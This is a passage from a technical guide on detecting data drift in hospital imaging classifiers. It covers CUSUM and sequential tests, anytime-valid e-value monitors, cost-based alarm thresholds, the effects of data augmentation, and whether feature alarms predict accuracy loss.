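A daily test discards everything it learned the day before. Seven slightly unusual days in a row can be strong evidence of drift, although no single day would raise an alarm. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total of such small deviations. If x is the day's score, μ its usual average and k an allowance for normal variation, the chart updates its total S each day by

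S = max(0, previous S + x − μ − k).

A CUSUM chart raises an alarm when its running total S exceeds a threshold h, and a second total tracks downward changes in the same way. Common choices are four standard deviations for h and half a standard deviation for k, the amount subtracted from each day's deviation before it is added to S. If S starts at zero and the score is 1.2, 0.3 and 1.5 standard deviations above average on three successive days, S goes to 0.7, 0.5 and 1.5.

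The table compares CUSUM with a three-sigma chart, which raises an alarm when a single day's score is more than three standard deviations from the average. Each number is the average wait in days before an alarm, assuming daily scores are independent and normally distributed.

| Chart | Until a false alarm | Until it detects a shift of 1 standard deviation | Until it detects a shift of 3 standard deviations |
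|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma | 370 | 44 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 168 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 465 | 10.4 | 2.6 |

With a threshold of 5, CUSUM raises fewer false alarms than the three-sigma chart and detects the small shift four times as fast, but it has no advantage for a large, sudden change.

Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) tested both charts on radiology images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*. They simulated a clinic that receives 100 images a day for 60 days. A neural network converted each image into features, and each day's score was the average cosine similarity between the features of that day's images and the mean features of the training images.

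In the first experiment, the clinic expected CT slices in the axial plane, but up to 1% of the images in the first month and 3% to 5% in the second came from other planes. CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the increase. The three-sigma chart raised one on day 34, but most later days were within its limits. In the second experiment, 2% to 4% of the images in a stream of chest X-rays were of other kinds, such as CT or bone images. CUSUM detected the increase on the day it began, while the three-sigma chart did poorly.

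The comparison may exaggerate CUSUM's advantage. Zamzmi and colleagues describe limits based on the standard deviation of individual images, but the average of 100 independent images has a standard deviation one tenth as large. If they used the same limits for the daily averages, the three-sigma chart was far less sensitive than it could have been. The CT network was also trained on labelled examples of the images it was supposed to detect, and a hospital will rarely have such examples for a future drift.

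In the third experiment, 3% to 5% of the X-rays were of children instead of adults. CUSUM detected this quickly but had raised false alarms before the change. The researchers suggest that some children's X-rays resemble those of adults, but that would explain missed children better than false alarms before the change. A more likely cause is that they took the usual average from training images. If that average is wrong by a quarter of the standard deviation of the daily score, the wait for a false alarm with h = 4 falls from 168 days to 74. If it is wrong by half, the wait falls to 27 days. With 100 images a day, half a standard deviation of the daily score is only a twentieth of the standard deviation between single images.

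The results for single images also show that the three-sigma rule can produce far more false alarms than expected in theory. It should flag 0.3% of normal images if the scores are normally distributed, but it flagged 12% of the axial CT slices and, in the comparison with children, 15% of the adult X-rays. The hospital should therefore measure the false-alarm rate of such a chart on its own images. Thirty days without drift are too few to measure it, because a chart that averages 168 days before a false alarm has only about a 16% chance of raising one in that time.

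### Choosing the time between false alarms

Instead of alpha, the hospital can specify how long the detector should run, on average, before a false alarm. Statisticians call this the average run length or expected run time. For independent tests it is 1/alpha, or 20 tests at an alpha of 0.05. Seldon's *Online Maximum Mean Discrepancy* describes a detector for which the user sets the expected run time and the size of a sliding window. The detector adds each new image to the window, drops the oldest, and recomputes MMD against a fixed reference. A longer expected run time means slower detection.

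This detector runs a test after every image, so its run time is measured in images, not days. At 50 X-rays a day, a run time of 200 means a false alarm about every four days. For a false alarm about every 200 days, the hospital has to specify a run time of 10,000.

Setting the threshold is difficult because successive windows share nearly all their images. If the first full window raises no alarm, the second probably won't either. With a constant threshold, the risk of a false alarm is therefore highest for the first full windows and then falls to an unknown lower level. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, report that the actual run time before a false alarm is often orders of magnitude longer than intended, which makes the detector less sensitive than the user wanted. They set the thresholds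 by simulation instead.

1. The software sets aside a random part of the old images as a simulated stream and uses the rest as the reference. For a window of W images, the stream needs 2W − 1.
2. It moves the window through the stream and computes MMD at each position. It repeats both steps many times with new random divisions.
3. For the first position, it chooses a threshold that a share alpha of the simulated streams exceed, and removes those streams.
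4. For the next position, it chooses a threshold that the same share of the remaining streams exceed, and so on.
5. After W positions, the window contains none of its original images, and the last threshold applies from then on.

The risk of a false alarm is then the same at every step. With an expected run time of 10,000 images, the hospital has a 14% chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days and, if none occurs, the same chance in the next 30.

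A change-point model applies the same principle to the whole history of scores. After each new score, it splits the history into an older and a newer part at every possible point and compares the largest difference between the parts with a threshold that rises over time. Ackerman and colleagues tested such a model on network features in batches of 16 images. After 59 batches of one kind of image, such as animals, they gradually replaced the images with another kind, such as plants. They compared the model with a rank-based test that used a sliding window and made no allowance for repeated testing.

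In 30 comparisons, the change-point model raised no false alarms, while the uncorrected test raised several in some comparisons and none in others. The change-point model took longer to detect drift, averaging 18 to 20 batches, compared with 13 to 14 for the uncorrected test. The published outline of the method sets alpha to 0.05 for every step, which would produce a false alarm every 20 batches on average. Since none occurred, the actual setting was probably much stricter.

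### Tests that remain valid at any time

An anytime-valid test limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the hospital monitors. The test is like a gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets, at fair odds, that the images have changed. If they haven't, the gambler can't expect to gain, so the probability of ever reaching 20 euros is at most 1 in 20. If it were 1 in 10, stopping at 20 euros would give the gambler an expected wealth of at least 2 euros from a stake of 1, which is impossible with fair bets. Raising the alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/alpha euros therefore keeps the probability of ever having a false alarm at or below alpha.

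Statisticians call the payoff from a stake of 1 euro an e-value, and the gambler's changing wealth a martingale. In a conformal martingale, the bets are on ranks. The software computes how unusual each new image is and ranks it among earlier ones, which gives a p-value between 0 and 1. Without drift, all values are equally likely. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses simple bets, one of which multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p, where p is the p-value. This factor is 1.4 for a p-value of 0.1 and 0.6 for 0.9, and its average without drift is exactly 1.

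Suppose that after a scanner change, all new images fall in the more unusual half, with p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. A gambler who places this bet on every image typically multiplies their wealth by 1.24 each time. Starting from 1 euro, they reach 20 euros after about 14 images and 100 euros after about 21, so lowering alpha from 0.05 to 0.01 delays the alarm by only about seven images.

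The hospital doesn't know when drift will begin, and a gambler who has been betting for months may have little money left when it does. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes PITMonitor, which divides the initial euro among bets with different starting times. The bet that starts at image t gets 1/(t(t + 1)) of it. After 1,500 images without drift, or 30 days at the hospital, a new bet has to grow 45-million-fold to reach the alarm threshold of 20 euros. In the scanner example, this takes about 81 images.

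The hospital can get a faster response if it accepts a weaker guarantee. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which Prinster and colleagues also use, starts a new bet of a full euro at every image and adds up the results. If it raises an alarm when the total reaches 10,000 euros, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 10,000 images. In the scanner example, it needs at most about 43 images, however long the quiet period was. *E-detectors* (2022) gives a general version of this guarantee. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes it as the first of its kind for many problems where the distribution's form is unknown. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that limiting the false-alarm probability instead of the average wait often makes detection slower.

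In experiments by Prinster and colleagues on three non-image datasets, the test with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm was modestly slower to detect a change than the Shiryaev-Roberts version, which averages at least 20,000 observations before a false alarm. The first test needed 116, 190 and 173 observations, and the Shiryaev-Roberts version needed 102, 156 and 143.

Farran compared PITMonitor with common detectors on 10,000 streams of artificial data. Each stream had 2,500 observations before an abrupt change. Farran set PITMonitor's alpha to 0.05 and ran the other detectors with the default settings of a popular software library.

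| Detector | Streams with a false alarm | Average delay in the other streams |
|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 observations |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 observations |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 observations |
| KSWIN | 97.1% | 16 observations |
| Page-Hinkley | 99.6% | 1 observation |

KSWIN repeats a KS test on a sliding window, Page-Hinkley is a relative of CUSUM, and DDM tracks the error rate. The default settings of KSWIN and Page-Hinkley would be useless for such a stream, although stricter settings might work well. ADWIN beat PITMonitor on both measures. When the change began in a small part of the data and spread, ADWIN needed 115 observations to detect it and PITMonitor needed 1,919. However, Farran points out that ADWIN's guarantee does not cover a whole stream, so its false-alarm rate could rise in longer streams.

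PITMonitor and the main monitor in WATCH both need the correct outcome for every observation. The hospital could instead use WATCH's secondary monitor, which needs no labels and ranks images by their distance from similar earlier ones. It could also bet on the entropy of the classifier's predictions, as Kuang and Xia did. In either case, the guarantee holds only if the images are exchangeable when nothing has changed. Seasonal changes or several X-rays of one patient can violate this assumption.

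### Setting the level from costs

A suitable level depends on how much harm false and late alarms do. Suppose the hospital tests once a day and expects one real change a year, of the strength used in the first table. Each false alarm takes staff four hours to investigate. Each day of undetected drift counts as 20 hours of staff time, for example because doctors have to recheck results. The table gives the expected total hours per year, and its last column gives the total if a day of undetected drift counts as 200 hours instead.

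| Alpha | False alarms per year | Days until detection | Total cost | Total cost if drift is ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18.3 | 1.3 | 98 hours | 323 hours |
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 49 hours | 354 hours |
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 65 hours | 641 hours |

In this calculation, an alpha of 0.01 is best in the first case and 0.05 in the second. The conventional 0.05 is therefore right only if false alarms do little harm compared with delay. The calculation leaves out the risk that staff start to ignore alarms, which is a reason to choose a somewhat stricter level.

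Ackerman and colleagues scored their detectors in a similar way, with one penalty for each false alarm and another that grew with the delay. When the maximum penalties were equal, the change-point model had the lower average loss. The uncorrected test was better only when the penalty for false alarms was very small.

If the hospital can't estimate these costs, it can start from the number of false alarms its staff can handle. Suppose it runs two tests a day in each of three departments, or 2,190 tests a year. To average no more than two false alarms a year, it needs an alpha of about 0.0009 per test, and any permutation test needs at least 1,094 shuffles to reach that level. The hospital should then simulate a change it cares about and check that the detector still finds it at this alpha. If it doesn't, larger windows or a CUSUM chart are better remedies than a higher alpha.

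### Checking the level on windows without drift

The practice windows that test the reference sample can also show whether the detector's false alarm rate matches the chosen alpha. With 200 independent windows and an alpha of 0.05, the hospital should see about 10 alarms, usually between 4 and 16. A count of 30 would mean something is wrong. The windows should contain images from consecutive days, as they will in use, because random selection from the whole archive would hide ordinary variation between days.

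The practice windows must not contain images from the reference sample. Cobb and colleagues warn that shared images make the two samples look too similar, which makes the threshold too low. Suppose the hospital uses a test that compares averages, draws practice windows of 200 images from its 2,000 reference images, and sets the threshold so that 5% of these windows exceed it. The real false-alarm rate will be about 8%, and it will be 26% with windows of 1,000 images.

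Very small levels are hard to check this way. If none of 200 windows raises an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. To confirm a rate of 0.001 or less, the hospital would need about 3,000 windows without an alarm, which would take more than eight years of daily monitoring. Correct false alarm rates at the 0.05 and 0.01 levels make the rate at a smaller level more credible but don't prove it.

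If there are too many alarms, the hospital should look for the cause before it lowers alpha. In the earlier example with training images as the reference, 89% of windows of 2,000 images raised a false alarm at an alpha of 0.05, and 45% would still do so at 0.001.

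## How does data augmentation affect a detector's reliability?

Data augmentation means changing images at random, for example by cropping, rotating or darkening them. Developers mostly use it in training, so that a network learns from more varied images than the original dataset contains. Augmented images can enter drift detection at four points, and they affect the alarms differently at each.

| What someone augments | Purpose | Effect on drift detection |
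|---|---|---|
| The deployed classifier's training images | Make its diagnoses depend less on, say, brightness | BBSD and uncertainty scores react less to such changes |
| The backbone's pretraining images | Learn general features, often without labels | The reference features react less to such changes |
| The reference sample | Cover conditions missing from the archive | The reference becomes more varied than real images |
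| The test windows | Simulate drift | The measured detection rate depends on whether training used the same operations |

### Training the deployed classifier

Suppose the developers of the pneumonia classifier train it on each X-ray at several random brightness levels, without changing its label. This teaches the classifier to give an X-ray the same score at every level. If it learns this completely, a new scanner that only darkens the images will not change the distribution of scores, so neither BBSD nor a test on entropy can detect the change. The hospital would welcome this if the diagnoses were just as accurate on dark images, because an alarm would only waste staff time.

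*Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023) defines features as invariant if their distribution stays the same when the environment changes. Training for invariance alone can make the features collapse. In the extreme case, every image gets the same vector, which is useless for both diagnosis and drift detection.

The classifier may have become less accurate even if the detector raises no alarm. *Control+Shift* (2024) found that augmentation made classifiers more robust to shifted images, but their accuracy still fell significantly. If the pneumonia classifier missed some faint opacities in darker images and wrongly flagged about as many healthy patients, the distribution of its scores might barely change.

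*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), the largest study of training methods, tested 21 detectors that score single images. It used 56 versions of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with different methods, and eight collections of unfamiliar images. Training with heavy augmentation, such as blending images or pasting parts of one into another, compressed the features and narrowed the range of the largest logits. Familiar and unfamiliar images then overlapped more. Performance fell most for detectors that relied on the classifier's outputs or on particular activation patterns, while those based on feature distances or feature statistics were more stable.

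The pairing of training method and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUC, far more than either did alone. A detector that works well with one version of a classifier may therefore do poorly after the developers change the augmentation, even if the architecture and training images stay the same. The hospital should repeat its detection tests after such an update. But most of the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of objects or textures, so the study provides little evidence about new scanners.

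### Mixup and uncertainty

Mixup is an augmentation that also changes the labels. It blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions:

new image = λ × image 1 + (1 − λ) × image 2.

If image 1 shows pneumonia, image 2 does not, and λ is 0.7, mixup trains the classifier to give the blend a pneumonia probability of 0.7. Ordinary training pushes probabilities toward 0 or 1. Mixup therefore tends to make a classifier less confident, which can correct overconfidence or cause underconfidence.

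Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, found that combining mixup with ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout lowered confidence too far. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mixup made all three kinds of ensemble they tried more accurate but worse calibrated. Averaging several networks already lowers confidence, and mixup's blended labels lower it further. On ImageNet, calibration error rose only from 2.0% to 2.1%. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) reports that calibration under mixup is also highly sensitive to the parameter that controls how λ, the blending weight, is drawn.

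Poor calibration does not necessarily make a drift detector worse. Suppose retraining a classifier with mixup halves the difference between its two logits for every X-ray. A pneumonia probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75, and 0.99 becomes 0.91, but the X-rays stay in the same order. A KS test uses only this order, so it gives the same result if the hospital recomputes the reference scores with the retrained classifier.

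Mixup does more harm if it changes how images rank by uncertainty. The AUC for recognizing unfamiliar images measures this because it depends only on the order of the scores. In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026), training with mixup lowered the AUC of the maximum softmax probability by 3.6%. The AUC fell by 15.3% for the energy score, which combines all the logits, and by 21.0% for ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the image. It rose by 2.5% for a score based on the nearest training images in feature space.

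As with the aerial photographs, averaging over a window makes up for much of such a loss if every image in the window has changed. If the scores are roughly normal, the test needs about 17 images on each side to reach a detection rate of 80% at an AUC of 0.75, compared with about 5 at an AUC of 0.90. If only one image in ten has changed, the test needs many more images in both cases, and the loss becomes harder to make up for.

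Other augmentations can improve uncertainty estimates. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) tested RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations, and AugMix, which blends several altered copies of the same image. Neither blends the labels of different images. The best models trained with each improved on every measure of reliability, especially calibration. Because these were the best of several models, a hospital might not get the same gain from a single training run.

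### Pretraining the backbone

Ramos and colleagues suspected that strong augmentation explained why self-supervised networks retained few traces of cameras and image processing. Several of these researchers later tested this in *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026). They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with RandAugment and with versions that removed or added operations, keeping the rest of the training the same. They then repeated the earlier test with a linear classifier and measured how much the traces interfered with object recognition.

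Removing an augmentation from training usually made the features more sensitive to traces of image processing and of the camera. Adding blur made them noticeably less sensitive to processing, such as compression and resizing, but had little effect on their sensitivity to camera traces. Combining colour changes, blur and conversion to greyscale greatly reduced sensitivity to both. DINOv2 is trained with the same combination, which fits its low sensitivity in the earlier study. A detector whose backbone was trained with strong blur may therefore miss a change in a hospital's sharpening software.

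The training labels also influence which traces a network keeps. Stojnić and colleagues recompressed the ImageNet photographs with 22 combinations of JPEG settings. When the settings were unrelated to the class, the features predicted them hardly better than chance. When images of the same class tended to share a setting, the features predicted the setting much better, as well as resizing and the camera's manufacturer and aperture. Similarly, if most of the pneumonia cases in a hospital's training data came from portable scanners, the classifier may have learned to use traces of those scanners, and BBSD would then respond to a change of scanner.

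Training rarely removes a property from the features completely. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) found that the more strongly the training images' colours varied, the less information about colour the features contained. But according to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), a self-supervised network does not become perfectly invariant, because its final projection, which users normally discard, absorbs part of the effect. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta and found that compressing an image or changing its brightness or contrast generally still shifted its features.

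Partial invariance makes drift harder to detect, but not impossible. Suppose a darker scanner shifts a feature by 0.5 standard deviations in a backbone trained without brightness changes, but by only 0.1 in one trained with them. A test that compares averages would need about 63 images in each sample to detect the shift with the first backbone and about 1,570 with the second.

This evidence is indirect because none of these studies trained a backbone with and without a particular augmentation and then counted how often a two-sample test raised an alarm. The results of Roschewitz and colleagues show that augmentation does not necessarily make a backbone unsuitable for drift detection, since SimCLR relies heavily on it and still gave the best features for detecting scanner changes. One possible reason is that X-rays and mammograms are greyscale, so a backbone that ignores hue and saturation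 loses no useful information. Another is that scanners can differ in ways that SimCLR's augmentations do not imitate.

### Teaching the backbone to notice a change

Training can also treat an altered image as different from the original. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) compared this approach with ordinary SimCLR. CSI still gives similar vectors to mildly altered copies, such as crops, but pushes the vectors of strongly altered copies, such as rotated ones, away from the original. It also trains the network to identify which strong alteration was applied.

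The researchers trained a network on a single CIFAR-10 class, such as horses, and measured how well it recognized images of the other nine classes as new. The score for each image combined its similarity to the nearest training image with the length of its feature vector. Ordinary SimCLR reached an AUC of 0.879. The table shows the results of adding one more transformation.

| Added transformation | Treated as the same image | Treated as a different image |
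|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.765 | 0.943 |
| Rearranging parts of the image | 0.731 | 0.907 |
| Noise | 0.855 | 0.893 |
| Blur | 0.880 | 0.892 |

The unfamiliar test images were ordinary, unrotated photographs, so the gain from rotation did not come simply from training on images like those in the test. Removing SimCLR's usual colour changes lowered the AUC to 0.788, so learning to ignore a property can also help, presumably when that property varies among normal images and does little to distinguish unfamiliar ones.

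The best transformation depends on the images. Photographs of textures look much the same at any angle, and treating rotated copies as different made detection worse than with ordinary SimCLR, while treating noisy copies as different improved it. For a hospital that wants to detect new scanners from chest X-rays, a simulated change in contrast or sharpness would be a natural choice, but this is untested. CSI scores single images for unfamiliar content, and its experiments included neither scanner changes nor two-sample tests. The hospital would also have to train a backbone itself instead of downloading one.

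### Augmenting the reference sample

A hospital with few old X-rays might add altered copies to its reference sample. It could also include altered images by accident, if staff prepare the reference sample with the software used to prepare the classifier's training images. Either way, the sample's features become more spread out than those of real images.

Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 and a new scanner raises its average by 0.5. The hospital compares averages at an alpha of 0.05 and wants to detect the change 80% of the time. With standard deviations s₁ in the reference and s₂ in the window, the number of images it needs on each side is

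n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁² + s₂²) / 0.5².

The first number in the brackets comes from alpha and the second from the detection rate. The table shows the result if augmentation doubles the standard deviation without changing the average. It also gives the window size needed with a fixed reference of 2,000 independent images.

| Augmented samples | Images needed on each side | Window needed with 2,000 reference images |
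|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 32 |
| Reference only | 157 | 34 |
| Reference and window | 251 | 134 |

If the reference set is large, augmenting only that set hardly affects a test that compares only averages, because the average of 2,000 images is precise even if the images vary widely. KS and MMD respond to any difference between the distributions, so they may report drift even when the scanner is the same, because the augmented reference images differ from real ones.

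If the feature is normally distributed, the KS gap between distributions with standard deviations of 2 and 1 is about 16 percentage points. With 200 images in each sample, a gap of 13.6 points triggers an alarm, so the detector would raise a false alarm in more than nine out of ten windows, and more often still with larger samples. The permutation test does not prevent this, because augmented and real images are not exchangeable.

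Raising the threshold until practice windows produce few alarms would stop the false alarms, but the detector would then miss some real faults. Suppose a scanner fault makes brightness vary more between images, doubling the feature's standard deviation. The gap from the original reference rises from 0 to 16 points, but the gap from the augmented reference falls from 16 points to 0, so the window looks more normal than it did before the fault.

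Augmenting both samples in the same way avoids the false alarms, but the detector then needs four times as many images as without augmentation. Adding more copies of each image helps less than adding the same number of new images, because copies of the same image are correlated. In the example, differences between the original images account for a quarter of the variance, so two copies of the same image have a correlation of 0.25. With five copies of every image in both samples, a test that treats all copies as independent would raise false alarms about 17% of the time. The hospital could instead average the five vectors from each image and count the average as one observation. It would then need about 100 images in each sample, compared with 63 without augmentation.

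The hospital should therefore process reference images exactly as the deployed system processes new ones, without random changes. If the reference set lacks images of, say, patients lying down, real examples are better than simulated ones because they also show how often patients are imaged in that position.

### Simulated drift in tests

Anyone who tests a detector on artificially darkened images should know whether the network trained on darkened images, because the overlap can distort the result. The detector will look worse than it would on other changes if the network learned to ignore darkness, and better if the network learned to recognize it, as CSI could.

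Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, checked for overlap between the image changes used in training and in the test by retraining their classifier. The classifier inspects product photographs for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. In the test, they randomly left each photograph unchanged, darkened it by 20% to 60%, or shrank its content by 5% to 15%. The full training used similar changes, so they trained a second version without zooming out or changing brightness, contrast or sharpness.

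| Inspection method | AUC, unchanged photographs | AUC, mixed photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 0.949 | 0.941 |
| Training without overlapping changes | 0.932 | 0.925 |
| CSAD | 0.977 | 0.681 |
| SALAD | 0.964 | 0.623 |

Overlap raised accuracy by nearly two points, but both versions of the classifier lost less than one point on the altered photographs, so overlap does not explain why the loss was so small. The second version still trained with blur and noise, which may have helped. CSAD and SALAD, two earlier methods, score photographs at least partly by their distance from normal ones. At the strongest settings, they scored most faultless products higher than a typical faulty one in an unchanged photograph.

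This ranking could be reversed for drift detection. Efe and Temizel wanted a score that lighting doesn't affect, but a hospital trying to detect images from a new scanner needs a score that changes when the images look different. SALAD's scores rose so consistently on the darkened photographs that a KS test on them would probably detect the change at once. A network's robustness to simulated changes is therefore not a reason to use its features to detect drift.

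Simulated changes can also be easier to detect than real ones. Tack and colleagues found that two widely used sets of unfamiliar images contained artefacts from faulty resizing. When they rebuilt the sets without the artefacts, CSI's AUC fell from 0.975 to 0.903 on one and from 0.976 to 0.933 on the other, because part of its earlier success had come from detecting the resizing.

Artificial changes can also exaggerate how much real changes would harm a model. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) tested five methods for finding faulty products. Artificial noise, blur, colour changes and distortions lowered their AUC by 17 to 42 points, while real changes in lighting, background and camera angle lowered it by 2 to 12. The two tests used different products, and the researchers chose how strong to make the artificial changes, so both factors may explain part of the difference.

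A more realistic method starts from the camera's raw sensor readings. The camera's software turns these into a finished image in steps such as white balance, noise reduction, sharpening and gamma correction, which brightens dark areas. In *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022) reproduced these steps in adjustable software. They ran 1,488 raw microscope and drone images through twelve versions of the process, producing 17,856 finished images of the same scenes.

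Noise added to a finished image can be unrealistic because real sensor noise arises before the camera processes the image. Suppose gamma correction takes the square root of each brightness value. An error of 0.01 in the sensor reading becomes about 0.025 in a dark area with a reading of 0.04, but only about 0.006 in a bright area with a reading of 0.64. Before noise reduction, real sensor noise would therefore be about four times as strong in the dark area. Ordinary augmentation adds equally strong noise everywhere, which this camera could not produce from such errors.

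Oala and colleagues' method simulates changes in the processing software but not in the lens or sensor, and it needs raw data, which many archives do not keep. Collecting images from several real cameras avoids both problems, but it is slow and expensive, and nobody can adjust the changes afterwards.

The hospital can use the same idea for a software update if the manufacturer lets it export unprocessed X-rays. Processing these with both the old and the new software would give two versions of each image. Staff can then draw the reference sample from one group of patients in the old version, and the windows from other patients in the new version. For a different scanner, they need real images from that scanner or a similar one. Artificial changes are still useful for finding the smallest change the detector can pick up, as long as staff separately report the results for operations that were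 used in training the classifier or the backbone.

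## Does an alarm mean that the model is performing worse?

Suppose the hospital's detector correctly raises an alarm a week after the new scanner arrives. The hospital knows that its X-rays have changed, but not whether the change affects the classifier's outputs or leads to more mistakes. A test on features can show that the images have changed, and a test on outputs, such as BBSD, can show that the change affects the outputs. To find out whether the classifier makes more mistakes, the hospital needs labels or an assumption that takes their place.

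A test on features from a separate backbone can't by itself measure how much a classifier's performance has dropped, because it gives the same result whichever classifier the hospital uses. The same new images can affect classifiers differently. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, aerial photographs from two unfamiliar collections reduced the performance of three network architectures by different amounts, and one collection caused larger drops than the other.

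Whether drift is harmful also depends on the measure of performance. Suppose the new scanner doubles the classifier's odds of pneumonia for every X-ray, so a probability of 0.2 becomes 0.33 and 0.5 becomes 0.67. The X-rays stay in the same order, so the AUC does not change. But the probabilities are now too high, and with a fixed threshold the classifier flags more healthy patients. Kelly and colleagues' mammography system had a similar problem in London.

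### Moving features without changing the diagnosis

Badea and colleagues designed an experiment to separate a change in the features from a change in the diagnoses. They applied two public chest X-ray classifiers, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR, to X-rays from a third collection. Each classifier's final linear layer computes a logit as a weighted sum of the 1,024 features.

The features of a linear layer with few outputs can change in many ways without affecting those outputs. Suppose a classifier has only two features and its pneumonia score is their sum. An X-ray with the features (3, 1) has a score of 4, and the score is still 4 if the features change to (5, −1). Shifting the features of every X-ray by (2, −2) would therefore leave all the diagnoses unchanged, but a test on the features could easily detect the shift.

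To find such a direction in the real classifiers, Badea and colleagues started with the direction v in which the reference features varied most and removed the part that affects the outputs:

v_null = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv.

W contains the layer's weights, with one row per output, and ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which equals the ordinary inverse if one exists. In the two-feature example, W is (1, 1). If v is (1, 0), then Wv is 1 and WWᵀ is 2, so the formula subtracts (0.5, 0.5) and leaves (0.5, −0.5). Moving the features in this direction raises one and lowers the other by the same amount.

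The real layers have 18 outputs, but seven of them have weights so close to zero that they give practically the same value for every image. The other 11 leave 1,013 of the 1,024 directions without any effect on the outputs. (The seven inactive outputs are also a warning for users of BBSD, since a Bonferroni correction would count them although they can't reveal anything.)

Badea and colleagues moved the features of each classifier by three distances, which gave six cases. No output changed by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. MMD on the features, reduced to 64 principal components, raised an alarm in all six cases, while MMD on the logits of five selected findings raised none. The feature alarms correctly detected a change in the features, but that change did not make the classifiers perform worse.

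The moves were not unusually large, since their MMD values fell within the range that Badea and colleagues measured for altered images. But they moved the features directly, and a real scanner change might never move them in exactly this way. The experiment proves that a feature alarm can be harmless, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

They also tried the opposite, making the smallest change to the features that would add the same amount to all five logits. With the two main classifiers, the feature test detected five of the six changes and the output test detected three. With two other networks, the feature test detected none of the six, while the output test detected all four of the larger ones. Feature tests can therefore miss changes that affect the outputs.

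### How often image changes reached the outputs

The researchers then altered the X-rays themselves in ten ways, including brightness, blur, noise, rotation and covering the centre of the image. They tested three strengths of each change on two classifiers, for 60 combinations in total. With windows of 200 images and an alpha of 0.05, the feature test raised an alarm in 97% of the combinations and the output test in 52%.

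The remaining 48% could still have been harmful. Unlike the movements in ignored directions, these alterations generally changed the outputs too, and a larger window might have revealed more of those changes. For a typical alteration, about 87% of the squared change in the features lay in directions that the five outputs ignore. The other 13% lay in directions that affect the outputs, compared with only 0.5% for a change in a random direction.

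False alarms can't explain the gap between the two tests. Badea and colleagues compared unaltered images with other unaltered images, using 30 windows for each combination of test and classifier. One or two windows in each set of 30 raised an alarm, whether the comparison was within the reference sample or between it and the test images. This is consistent with an alpha of 0.05, although 30 windows are too few to rule out a true rate of 15%.

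### Which signals predicted harm

Badea and colleagues had labels for all the images, so they could measure how much each alteration harmed the classifiers. They calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the finding is present, 0 if not). They also measured calibration error, AUC, and the F1 score at a fixed threshold. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases that the classifier flags.

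For each signal, they fitted a simple relation between the signal and the harm, using nine of the ten kinds of alteration and one classifier. They then predicted the harm from the tenth kind for the other classifier. The table divides the average error of these predictions by the error of a baseline that always predicts the average harm. A value below 1 means using the signal reduced the error.

| Signal | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC | F1 at a fixed threshold |
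|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average features | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| MMD on features | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Change in average probabilities | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

The change in average probabilities was the best guide to calibration but worse than the baseline for AUC and F1. This makes sense because a scanner that raises every probability spoils the calibration without changing the order of the images. The signal also has an advantage for the Brier score, since both are calculated from the same probabilities. MMD on features was best for AUC and F1. MMD on probabilities was almost as good for AUC and was the only signal in the table that helped with all four measures.

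Badea and colleagues tested only the Brier results for statistical significance. Both probability signals beat the baseline, but neither feature signal did. Calibration error fell in 22 of the 60 combinations, so an alarm can accompany an improvement in calibration.

The main weakness is that the classifiers performed worse than planned. The researchers had decided beforehand to require an average AUC of at least 0.75, but the two classifiers reached only 0.733 and 0.714 on the new collection. The plan did not cover this case, so the researchers kept both classifiers and limited their conclusions. The ignored directions follow from the algebra regardless of accuracy, but the signals might rank differently with better classifiers.

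They therefore repeated the study with two other networks, which had AUCs of 0.765 and 0.772. The feature test again detected all six movements in ignored directions, and the output test detected none. On altered images, the feature test raised an alarm in 57 of 60 combinations, although the median increase in the Brier score was only 0.0006 for one network and 0.0004 for the other. This time, however, the feature signals predicted the Brier score better than the baseline, with ratios of 0.54 and 0.59. The finding that features do not predict this kind of harm is therefore less certain than the finding that they can change without harm.

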